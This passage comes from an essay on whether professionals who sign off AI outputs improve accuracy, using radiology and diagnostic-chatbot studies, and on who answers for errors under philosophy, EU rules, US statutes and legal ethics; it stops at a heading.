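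This treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in medicine. Let R be how many times worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm. If a share m of the AI's negative results are missed cases, checking negatives does more good than harm when m × d × R > (1 − m) × f. For positive results, of which a share a are false alarms, the condition is a × d > (1 − a) × f × R. The retinal program from the first example, used where one patient in ten has the disease, would be wrong in about one negative result in 65 and about half of its positives. If R is 20 and the reviewer catches half the errors of either kind, she could wrongly overturn up to 16% of the correct negatives and still do more good than harm. The limit for correct positives is only about 2.4%, so a signer has much more room to add alarms than to cancel them.

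### Who is right when the doctor and the software disagree

Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, published the largest count of such disagreements among the studies discussed here. They compared radiologists' readings of 32,501 CT scans with those of software made by Aidoc, in patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism). *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of scans. The radiologist was right in 85.6% of cases where the software flagged a clot and the radiologist rejected it, and in 89.8% of cases where the radiologist reported a clot that the software had not flagged.

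The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* uses this study to argue that a person's value lies in the rare, hard case. For this software, the results support that claim. The radiologists were right in roughly 635 of about 715 disagreements with it, far more than the half they needed to improve on its accuracy.

They were wrong in the other 80 or so, which means that they spoiled about 0.25% of the software's right answers. That is a very low rate, yet it is also the break-even point for a reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time. The software in this study was wrong in about 2% of cases. If a later version cut that to 0.5%, and the radiologists went on overriding it as they do now, they would have to catch more than half of its remaining errors to be of any use. (A comparison of disagreements also cannot count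 the clots that both missed.)

Another study of lung clots points the other way. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* describes running a program on 3,316 scans that radiologists had already reported. Two readers then re-examined the scans to establish the correct answers. The radiologists had missed 60 of 717 clots and the program missed 23. Both rarely raised false alarms. They disagreed on 95 scans and the program was right on about 70, so a reviewer who replaced its answers with the original reports would have raised the number of errors from 25 to 69.

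The two results may be compatible. If the Northwell radiologists saw the software's alerts before they finished their reports, many who had overlooked a clot would have looked again and agreed with the software, leaving only the disagreements that remained after a second look. In the retrospective study nobody took a second look, so the disagreements include all the clots that a radiologist would have accepted once shown them.

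*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* compared errors made by the software alone, by radiologists alone and by radiologists using the software at three centres. The software made 43 errors, 36 of them false alarms, and the radiologists made 29, 17 of them missed clots. Radiologists using the software made seven. (The paper reports a 75.9% reduction against either one alone, but a fall from 43 to seven is 84%.) A radiologist can recognise the software's typical mistake, such as taking a lymph node for a clot, while her own typical mistake is to overlook a clot that she would accept if she saw it. Review works well here because the two make different errors, which are easy to judge once someone has marked the place on the scan.

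Mammograms show how much the direction of an override matters. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, lists who was right whenever a reader and the software disagreed. Its counts can be sorted by what the reader did:

| Reader | Flagged a scan that the software cleared: reader right | Cleared a scan that the software flagged: reader right |
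|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 66 of 83 (80%) | 79 of 236 (33%) |
| Senior residents | 60 of 83 (72%) | 82 of 297 (28%) |
| Junior residents | 97 of 155 (63%) | 181 of 683 (27%) |

Even the consultants were wrong two times in three when they cleared a scan that the software had flagged. Taken alone, the table would support letting a signer add alarms freely but requiring a second opinion before she cancels one, but cancer was much more common in the Singapore study than in real screening. At least one consultant reading in nine involved a woman with cancer, compared with fewer than one woman in a hundred in the Swedish screening trial. Most women flagged in ordinary screening are healthy, so clearing a flagged scan would be right far more often, perhaps nine times in ten or better. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a signer needs to be right about 95% of the time when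 she clears a flagged scan, and the Singapore data can't show whether she would be.

Groups of readers do better than this. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, at least five radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. But hospitals don't have five radiologists sign each X-ray, and when a single radiologist disagreed with the tool, most of her colleagues would often have disagreed with her too.

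### Why good software makes reviewers worse

So far the reviewer's habits have been treated as fixed, but they change with the software. Automation bias lowers d, because a reviewer who relies on the AI stops noticing when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When the researchers had deliberately made it wrong, accuracy fell to between 20% and 45%. The most experienced radiologists did best with the wrong suggestions, but even they gave an incorrect rating more than half the time.

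The best group corrected about 45% of wrong answers and spoiled about 20% of right ones, so by this formula its review would help only if the AI were wrong more than 31% of the time. For the least experienced group, the threshold is 50%. Radiologists are probably more careful in a real clinic, since no patient depended on their ratings in the experiment. Knowing they were being tested may also have made them more or less careful. But the experiment's figures would have to be off by a very large factor for reviewers like these to improve a tool that errs in 1% of cases.

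The same paper describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua on recruiters who assessed job applications with an AI's help. Those who had the better AI read the applications less carefully, and performed worse, than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Reading less carefully is reasonable for anyone short of time, because checking a reliable source is rarely worth the effort. But it greatly reduces what the signature adds. Suppose that as an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the reviewer becomes less vigilant and catches only 20% of its errors instead of 50%. Her review then does more harm than good if she spoils more than about one right answer in 1,000.

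In other experiments, reviewers trusted the AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes work by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays and gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This fault doesn't offset the opposite one, because trusting wrong answers lowers d, distrusting right ones raises f, and both make review less useful. A radiologist could easily do both, accepting wrong suggestions that look plausible and rejecting right ones that look strange.

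A study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system, who read 117,063 scans for lung clots before and after the hospitals introduced an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. The researchers suggest that the radiologists may have learned which flags to trust, or may have begun to defer to the software.

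The override rate doesn't measure whether a professional's review makes the AI's answers more accurate. Suppose software flags 100 scans for clots and 14 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who rejects 11 of the false alarms and one real clot leaves four errors. Another who rejects five of the false alarms and seven real clots leaves 16, two more than if nobody had reviewed the scans. Both radiologists overrode 12 flags, so a hospital that tracked only how often they disagreed with the software would rate them the same.

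The radiologists' cursor data show the same ambiguity. Those who hovered over about 8% of the software's alerts, apparently ignoring it, agreed with 81% of its flags. Those who paid close attention, hovering over 45%, also agreed with 81%. The group in between, who hovered over 26%, agreed with 91%.

Follow-up scans are only weak evidence of whether radiologists were right to override the software. When a radiologist had reported a clot that the software did not flag, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and software agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or blood thinners may have dissolved the clot in the meantime. Only 3.8% of patients came back, presumably because something worried their doctors. After the software was introduced, death rates stayed roughly the same while the number of these scans each radiologist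 read per month nearly doubled. That is mildly reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but it reveals little about what the radiologists' overrides contributed.

Some faults are visible only across many answers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some participants received discriminatory advice, and others received advice designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Each rejection may have looked plausible on its own. A regulator testing the tool can find this kind of bias by comparing many decisions, but a person signing one decision at a time mostly cannot.

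### Comparing the pair with its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation). But the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

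When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as someone signing off does. One team had used the same AI interface and the same pool of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a guess, but it fits both tasks, and it implies that a reviewer whose software outperforms her may also be poor at judging when to trust it.

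Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), a loss that is, if anything, slightly larger than before.

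AI agents found the papers, chose which to include and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. The results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies, so a gross error is less likely. Results vary widely between experiments, so some pairs do better than either the human or the AI alone.

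These averages are also of limited use in deciding whether to keep a signer, because they count trivial and disastrous errors equally. A reviewer who introduced ten small errors and stopped one fatal dose would look harmful in such an analysis but might well be worth keeping.

The 2026 analysis also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work than when both worked on the same thing. This finding is exploratory, and the 2024 analysis had only three experiments in which the researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few to show anything. Still, the 2026 finding suggests that reviewing everything may be the wrong job for the professional. ChestLink leaves radiologists the X-rays it does not classify as normal, and the program in the Swedish mammography trial directed the second radiologist to the women at higher risk. In both, the professional works on cases where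 the software's answer is less certain and her corrections are more likely to be needed.

### When the AI sees the patient and the doctor signs later

Google has tested an arrangement in which the doctor never meets the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted the company's medical chatbot, AMIE, to take a patient's history without giving the patient a diagnosis or recommending treatment. After the conversation, AMIE writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. An overseeing doctor later reads and edits the write-up, then decides whether to send the message or ask for another consultation.

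The researchers tried this on 60 invented cases with actors playing the patients. Twenty family doctors early in their careers and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. The overseeing doctors did not know who had written each note. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the family doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The real gap is probably smaller, since none of these clinicians normally work by typing to a patient without being allowed to give advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates clinicians.

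The overseeing doctors approved AMIE's message, sometimes after edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent doctors judged that the edits improved AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 20. By the rule for overrides, the overseers reduced the quality of the diagnoses. Yet they tended to improve the notes of the less accurate human groups when they edited them. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern.

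The overseers' job went beyond diagnosis. Many of their edits shortened the notes or added an instruction to send the patient for more urgent care, and such an instruction could save a life without improving the list of diagnoses. The edits' effect on treatment plans was also less clearly negative than their effect on diagnoses. However, the independent doctors thought that in most cases the overseers had not edited the notes as they should have. The overseers also relied on the questions the chatbot had asked. It covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, more than either human group did, but the rest were missing from the transcript. Overseers could have asked for another consultation whenever an important question was missing, but they rarely did.

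Reviewing a case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text, although the consultation figure comes from an earlier study. The saving is modest, and on this evidence the reviewer adds little to the diagnosis.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients. At a Boston clinic, 100 people chatted with AMIE up to five days before their urgent-care appointments, and their doctors received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, the diagnosis in the patient's record was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Doctors who didn't know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, but the clinic's doctors were better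 at making plans practical and affordable.

The study had no control group, and the clinic's doctors had read AMIE's list before making their own, so it may have influenced their diagnoses. A doctor also watched every conversation live, ready to stop it, and corrected errors with the patient afterwards. No doctor had to intervene, but by the 3/n rule, intervention could still be needed in up to 3% of conversations. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

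The doctors' advantage on practicality suggests where a signature might help. Unlike AMIE, they could examine the patient and knew their own clinic. The 2025 overseers had neither advantage, because everything they knew about a case came through the chatbot.

### Signatures at 1.2 seconds each

A signature can also add nothing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the diagnosis was not one for which Cigna would pay for the treatment, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account, describing the software as a simple tool for paying claims faster and pointing out that patients had already had the treatment.

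Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. Both d and f were close to zero, so the signatures barely changed the software's error rate. The software was not an AI that outperformed doctors. It only matched codes against a list, so it could not take into account why a particular patient needed an unusual test. Only the doctor could have found out. The case is therefore evidence about what happens to signatures when there are too many claims to review, not evidence for or against relying on a tool that outperforms doctors. If the AI were excellent, a signature given in 1.2 seconds would not reduce accuracy, but the patient would still be wrong to think that a doctor had considered the case.

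Review becomes harder to justify paying for as AI improves. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer catches half its errors, she finds one error in every 40 cases on average. At five minutes a case, that is a little over three hours per error found. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time and she still catches half its errors, each one takes about 33 hours to find. Employers then have a reason to ask for shorter reviews, and a reviewer who rarely finds an error has less reason to resist.

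Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note, which the clinician must sign. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analysed 484 comments about such notes on Reddit forums for clinicians. One commenter warned that a fabrication becomes the signer's responsibility as soon as she signs. Another complained that proofreading is "disincentivized in any model that rewards productivity above everything else". A third leaves most of the AI's assessments and plans unchanged. These people chose to post, so their comments cannot show how common such problems are. The comments are still worrying, because the scribe is close to the best case for a signature, since the clinician was in the room and can compare the note with what she remembers. One doctor who had seen a husband and wife together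 found this way that the program had given the wife her husband's internal bleeding as well as her own bone problem. The doctor said "it all sounded reasonable", and a colleague who signed the same note without having been there would have had no way to notice the error.

### Replacing the signer's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have debated a version of the signer's problem for years, mostly with human experts in mind. Linda Zagzebski holds that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, their judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. The argument is that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own view into theirs moves you, on average, away from the truth. Applied to AI, this implies that a doctor whose tool reads X-rays better than she does should sign what it proposes and set aside her own reading.

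Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects AI preemptionism, the view that an AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. He objects that an AI can lack facts its user has, and that its record of success tempts the user to assume it has already considered them. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when something is wrong, but a program often gives no such warning. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is also left with no reasons at all. Lange proposes treating an AI's answer as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. The user still defers by default. She should hold back if the question lies outside the domain where the tool was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if she has evidence that the tool plausibly did not consider.

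A professional can use these conditions as a checklist when deciding whether to sign. A doctor who learns that a patient on blood thinners has had black stools has evidence that the renewal software never collected, and she should refuse to sign. A doctor who only reads the same X-ray differently from the tool has much less reason to refuse. If she is clearly less accurate than the tool, she is not the "comparably reliable" authority that the third condition describes, so she would usually sign the same answers under Lange's view as under Zagzebski's.

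The views differ on how sure she should be afterwards. In the earlier fracture example, the tool was wrong in 18 of the 116 cases on which it and the specialist disagreed, but in only two of the 884 on which they agreed. If she always signs the tool's answer, 20 patients in 1,000 get a wrong result, compared with 100 if she always signs her own. But if she orders a CT scan whenever they disagree, and the scan is always right, 116 patients are scanned and only two wrong results remain. The preemptionist discards the information that identifies those 116 patients. Weighing the specialist's opinion uses it, even though her opinion is less accurate than the tool's and should almost never override it on its own.

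This works only if she forms her opinion before she sees the tool's answer. If the answer is on the screen while she reads the X-ray, automation bias will lead her to agree with it in some of the cases where her disagreement would have been most valuable. Reading first would also answer Lange's worry that experts who always defer lose the skill to notice when a tool has gone wrong. But it gives up most of the time the tool would save her, so a hospital might have her read first for a random sample of patients and accept the tool's answer for the rest.

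Lange thinks few current systems have earned default deference, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice trouble. He considers narrow medical imaging tools the closest. His view therefore applies to few systems today, but it also means that the usual alternative, a doctor following a poorly tested chatbot because it sounds authoritative, is irrational on both accounts.

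*Experts or Authorities?* rejects the premise that they share, because on its account a program lacks the understanding that expertise requires. Trust, and any obligation to rely on a superior source, then belong to the hybrid of person and tool. One might reply that a thermometer understands nothing either, yet a doctor should believe it over her hand on the patient's forehead. A program's lack of understanding doesn't change how overrides affect accuracy. Still, the idea of the hybrid has a practical consequence that the other two views lack. A signed answer is the product of a particular person working with a particular tool, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that some radiologists rejected half of the clots their software flagged while others accepted nearly all of them. These are very different hybrids with the same approved software, and a regulator's test of the software alone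 does not reveal how accurate either one is. The hospital could find out by measuring d and f for each signer, for instance with a few planted errors. It might find that some of its radiologists improve on the software and that others should stop overriding it.

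## Who answers for errors, in law and in professional rules

Suppose a hospital finds that a clot-detection program is less accurate when one of its radiologists overrides it, and tells her to stop. She obeys and signs a report that misses a clot, and the patient nearly dies. In most legal systems, she would be the first person considered for liability because she signed the report, even though the developer's program missed the clot and the hospital told her to accept its answer.

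Whether that is fair depends on what holding someone answerable is for. The victim needs money for care and lost earnings. Anyone who could prevent the next error needs a reason to take more care. The patient and other hospitals need to know what went wrong. If somebody was at fault, an apology, a reprimand or the loss of a licence should express that. A malpractice suit is meant to serve all four purposes, but different people are suited to each.

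| Job | Signing professional | Hospital or firm | Developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating the victim | Only as far as her insurance goes | Usually | If it is solvent and the law or a contract makes it liable | Yes |
| Deterring carelessness | In her own reading and her decision to sign | In choosing tools, staffing and workloads | In design, testing and updates | Only through premiums and conditions of cover |
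| Explaining the error | What she saw and why she signed | Which version ran, and who reviewed its output | Why the program failed, as far as anyone can tell | No |
| Expressing fault | If she was careless | If it was careless | If it was careless | No |

Liability does little to reduce errors when it falls on people who cannot prevent them. Suppose a program reads a million scans a year and seriously harms one patient in 10,000, at a cost of €200,000 each, or €20 million a year. If retraining the program for €5 million would halve the harm, a developer who pays the damages will do it, because it saves €10 million a year. If the 1,000 radiologists who sign the reports pay instead, each loses an average of €20,000 a year, and none of them can retrain the program. Their losses would affect the developer only if many of them refused to use the program.

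The incentive is weaker in practice, because most victims never file a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, compared hospital records with claims in New York State and found that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. At that rate the developer would expect to pay €300,000 a year instead of €20 million, and the retraining would cost more than it saved. So damages cannot replace a regulator that measures the error rate.

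### A person paid to take the blame

Suppose a hospital lets a diagnostic AI work without review and hires a man to be responsible for it. He cannot see the cases, change the software or switch it off. When it harms someone, he apologises, goes before the disciplinary board and pays the fine, and the hospital pays him well to do so. Similarly, the press law in imperial Germany required newspapers to name a responsible editor, and some employed a *Sitzredakteur* ("sitting editor"), whose main duty was to serve the prison sentences imposed for what the newspaper printed.

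The victim gets compensation if the hospital has insured the man, though the hospital could just as well have insured itself. The man can't give anyone an explanation because he knows nothing about the case.

Punishing him gives him no reason to take care, since there is no care he could take, but it may give the hospital one. If each error costs him €50,000 and the AI makes ten a year, he should refuse any salary below €500,000. The hospital would then pay for the errors through his salary and could save money by choosing a better tool. But this only works if he knows the error rate and has other jobs to choose from. A hospital that hid the error rate or hired someone desperate would pay less than the full cost of its errors.

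When he apologizes, he is not admitting a fault of his own, because nothing he did caused the error. He may be at fault for lending his name, and the hospital for buying it, but their fault is deceiving patients, which would be wrong even if the AI never made a mistake. His position also differs from that of a government minister who resigns over a blunder the minister knew nothing about. The resignation may show the public that someone takes the matter seriously, but the minister could have run the department differently, while the man in the hospital could not have done anything to prevent the error.

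If the hospital gives him monthly figures on the AI's errors and the power to switch it off, ignoring a bad month would be careless. He can explain why he left the system running, and a board can reasonably blame him for that decision. He still does not need to be better than the AI at diagnosis.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can answer for a machine. It starts from the principle that a person is justly responsible only for what she controls, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. A learning machine can change its own rules while it works, so neither maker nor operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines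 an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, and nobody else had control either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Many approved medical tools do not fit this description, because their makers lock the software before release. Locking helps only a little, since nobody can say in advance which patient a locked program will misjudge. A better reply is that people can often control an error rate without controlling any single error. The maker of the retinal program chose how many missed cases to accept, and the FDA agreed. Drug companies also cannot predict which patient a drug will harm, but they can answer for the rate of harm and for disclosing it.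 Matthias partly concedes this in his notes, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without advertising its dangers, and that society chooses to use some risky technologies because the benefits outweigh the risks.

Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. In many countries, product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A smaller gap remains for errors that happen even though everyone chose sensibly, where victims may be owed money although nobody deserves blame.

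Matthias considers having an expert verify every diagnosis but dismisses this because the cancer program he discusses was meant for places without experts. He does not consider the case in which experts are plentiful but less accurate than the machine. In that case, a verifying expert has the power to choose but may lack the knowledge that Matthias's idea of control requires.

### The testimony gap

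Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument from actions to claims. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it with reasons and acting consistently with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not really asserted it. On this view, if machines can't be responsible for what they do, they can't assert anything, and their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for the machine.

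The conclusion that unvouched output is worthless looks too strong, given an example from Brandom himself. He describes a parrot trained to squawk "that is red" at red things, and allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together, as with a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady can answer that somebody has to find out that the parrot is reliable, and that most of us take that person's word for it. They say we overlook the gap because a person has usually vouched for a machine long before we use it.

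This describes certification well and explains why "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification. A doctor who says that is disowning the claim, but one who says "it found 87% of cases in a trial with an outside reading centre" is giving a reason to trust it. Sparrow and Flenady don't require her to explain the program's inner workings. It may be enough that someone whose judgement her peers respect has watched it perform reliably over time. The community can withdraw her entitlement to vouch for the program if that turns out badly, so in their view people can only cover the gap, not close it.

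One of their illustrations is out of date. They write that ChatGPT can state what follows from a thing being red but cannot stop at a red light, but software now drives cars that do. Their argument still holds because it also depends on whether anyone could hold the software responsible if it failed to stop. They also warn that simply naming someone to vouch for outputs she cannot assess could be as unjust as blaming her for an accident she could not prevent.

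### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in automated systems the nearest human operator unjustly absorbs the blame and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She says that designers, managers, regulators and operators share control, but news coverage and accident reports focus on the person who touched the controls last.

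Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system, when the core was losing it. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known about the clogging filters that started the trouble. Yet within two weeks a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, and the presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

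Operators can deserve some of the blame, however. Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone. They also criticised Uber, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Blaming her was fair, because she had some control and used it badly. But prosecutors brought no criminal charge against the company, which fits Elish's account.

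Elish's account applies to the radiologist who obeyed the hospital, because she had the formal power to reject the AI's answer but the hospital had told her not to. The man paid to take the blame is also a crumple zone, but one the hospital created deliberately.

### European duties to oversee

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides the work of overseeing "high-risk" systems, which include most AI in medical devices, between their makers and users. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions and give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and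 authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears dangerous. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties fall on organisations, not the individual overseer, so the Act does not itself create a crumple zone. A hospital that names an overseer without giving her time or authority breaks the law. But the duties concern prevention and explanation, and neither article gives a patient harmed by the system a right to compensation.

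Neither article applies yet to most systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It did not change their wording but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to its recitals, this was because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late.

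The omnibus also exempts systems already on sale before their compliance date unless the maker later makes significant changes to the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a scanner program in 2027 and use it for a decade without either article applying.

For regulated products, the European Commission may also limit some of the makers' duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital will still have to appoint a competent overseer. The omnibus weakened a general duty to train staff in AI, which now "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of knowledge, but the stricter requirement for competent overseers remains.

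Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes almost superhuman overseers. The criticism is strongest for tools that outperform their users. An overseer can notice when a program returns nothing or reads the wrong patient's scan, but she probably can't tell that it has started missing slightly more tumours unless the hospital collects the outcomes and shows them to her.

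### When a person's decision counts as the machine's

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, or when national law authorises it with safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data.

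In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee confirm what the software decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which had supplied a poor score to a bank that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score arose and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to give one.

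The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could also apply to people who sign medical results without reading them. If a doctor nearly always confirms a program's output, a court might treat the output as the decision and her signature as irrelevant. A Dutch appeal court reasoned this way in 2023, when it found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. In 2025 the Court of Justice added, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, that a person subject to an automated decision may demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that providing the formula is not enough.

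### Decisions reserved for licensed people

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and only after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must also let regulators inspect the software.

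The act sensibly still lets software approve claims, since a wrongful denial may deprive a patient of treatment, while a wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer money. But it sets no minimum time for a physician to spend on a denial. California already reserved such denials for clinicians before AI became an issue, and that requirement alone does not rule out a doctor who signs a batch at 1.2 seconds a claim. The new wording gives regulators a better case against her employer because it specifies what she must consider, but enforcing it requires someone to check the records.

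Several states have restricted AI in psychotherapy. Illinois went furthest in August 2025, when it limited the provision of therapy to licensed professionals and barred AI from communicating therapeutically with clients, making independent therapeutic decisions or detecting emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. The therapist keeps full responsibility for everything the AI produces, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada banned AI from providing mental health care directly and banned companies from advertising that it can, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and gives a company a defence against some charges of unlawful practice if it files a detailed safety policy and follows it.

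These statutes deter and prohibit, but they mostly do not settle who is liable for harm. *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 state bills relevant to mental health AI up to May 2025, of which 20 had become law. Forty-nine of the bills required a human to monitor, approve or take part in the service, and only 11 allocated liability for harm. Illinois's ban also removes a possible alternative for people who can't find or afford a therapist, and it generates no evidence on whether that alternative would have been safe.

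### What a lawyer must check

American lawyers may use AI as long as they answer for the work. In July 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which applies lawyers' existing duties to AI. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities enforce their own rules. Lawyers must understand a tool's limits, protect clients' secrets, supervise the people who use it and correct false statements to a court. They must not leave work that requires professional judgement to the tool alone. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend, even when AI makes the work faster.

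How much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts herself, and found the summaries accurate, she need not read all the rest. This lets her certify the tool for one job instead of signing off on each answer. The committee does not say how large the test must be. By the 3/n rule, 100 flawless summaries are compatible with an error rate of 3%.

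The rules for court filings are stricter. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments have support, to the best of her knowledge after reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that existing rules make lawyers gatekeepers for the accuracy of their filings. It is easy to hold a lawyer responsible for a false citation, because anyone can look the case up. It would be far harder to establish whether an AI's legal strategy was better than the lawyer's own.

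### The engineer's seal

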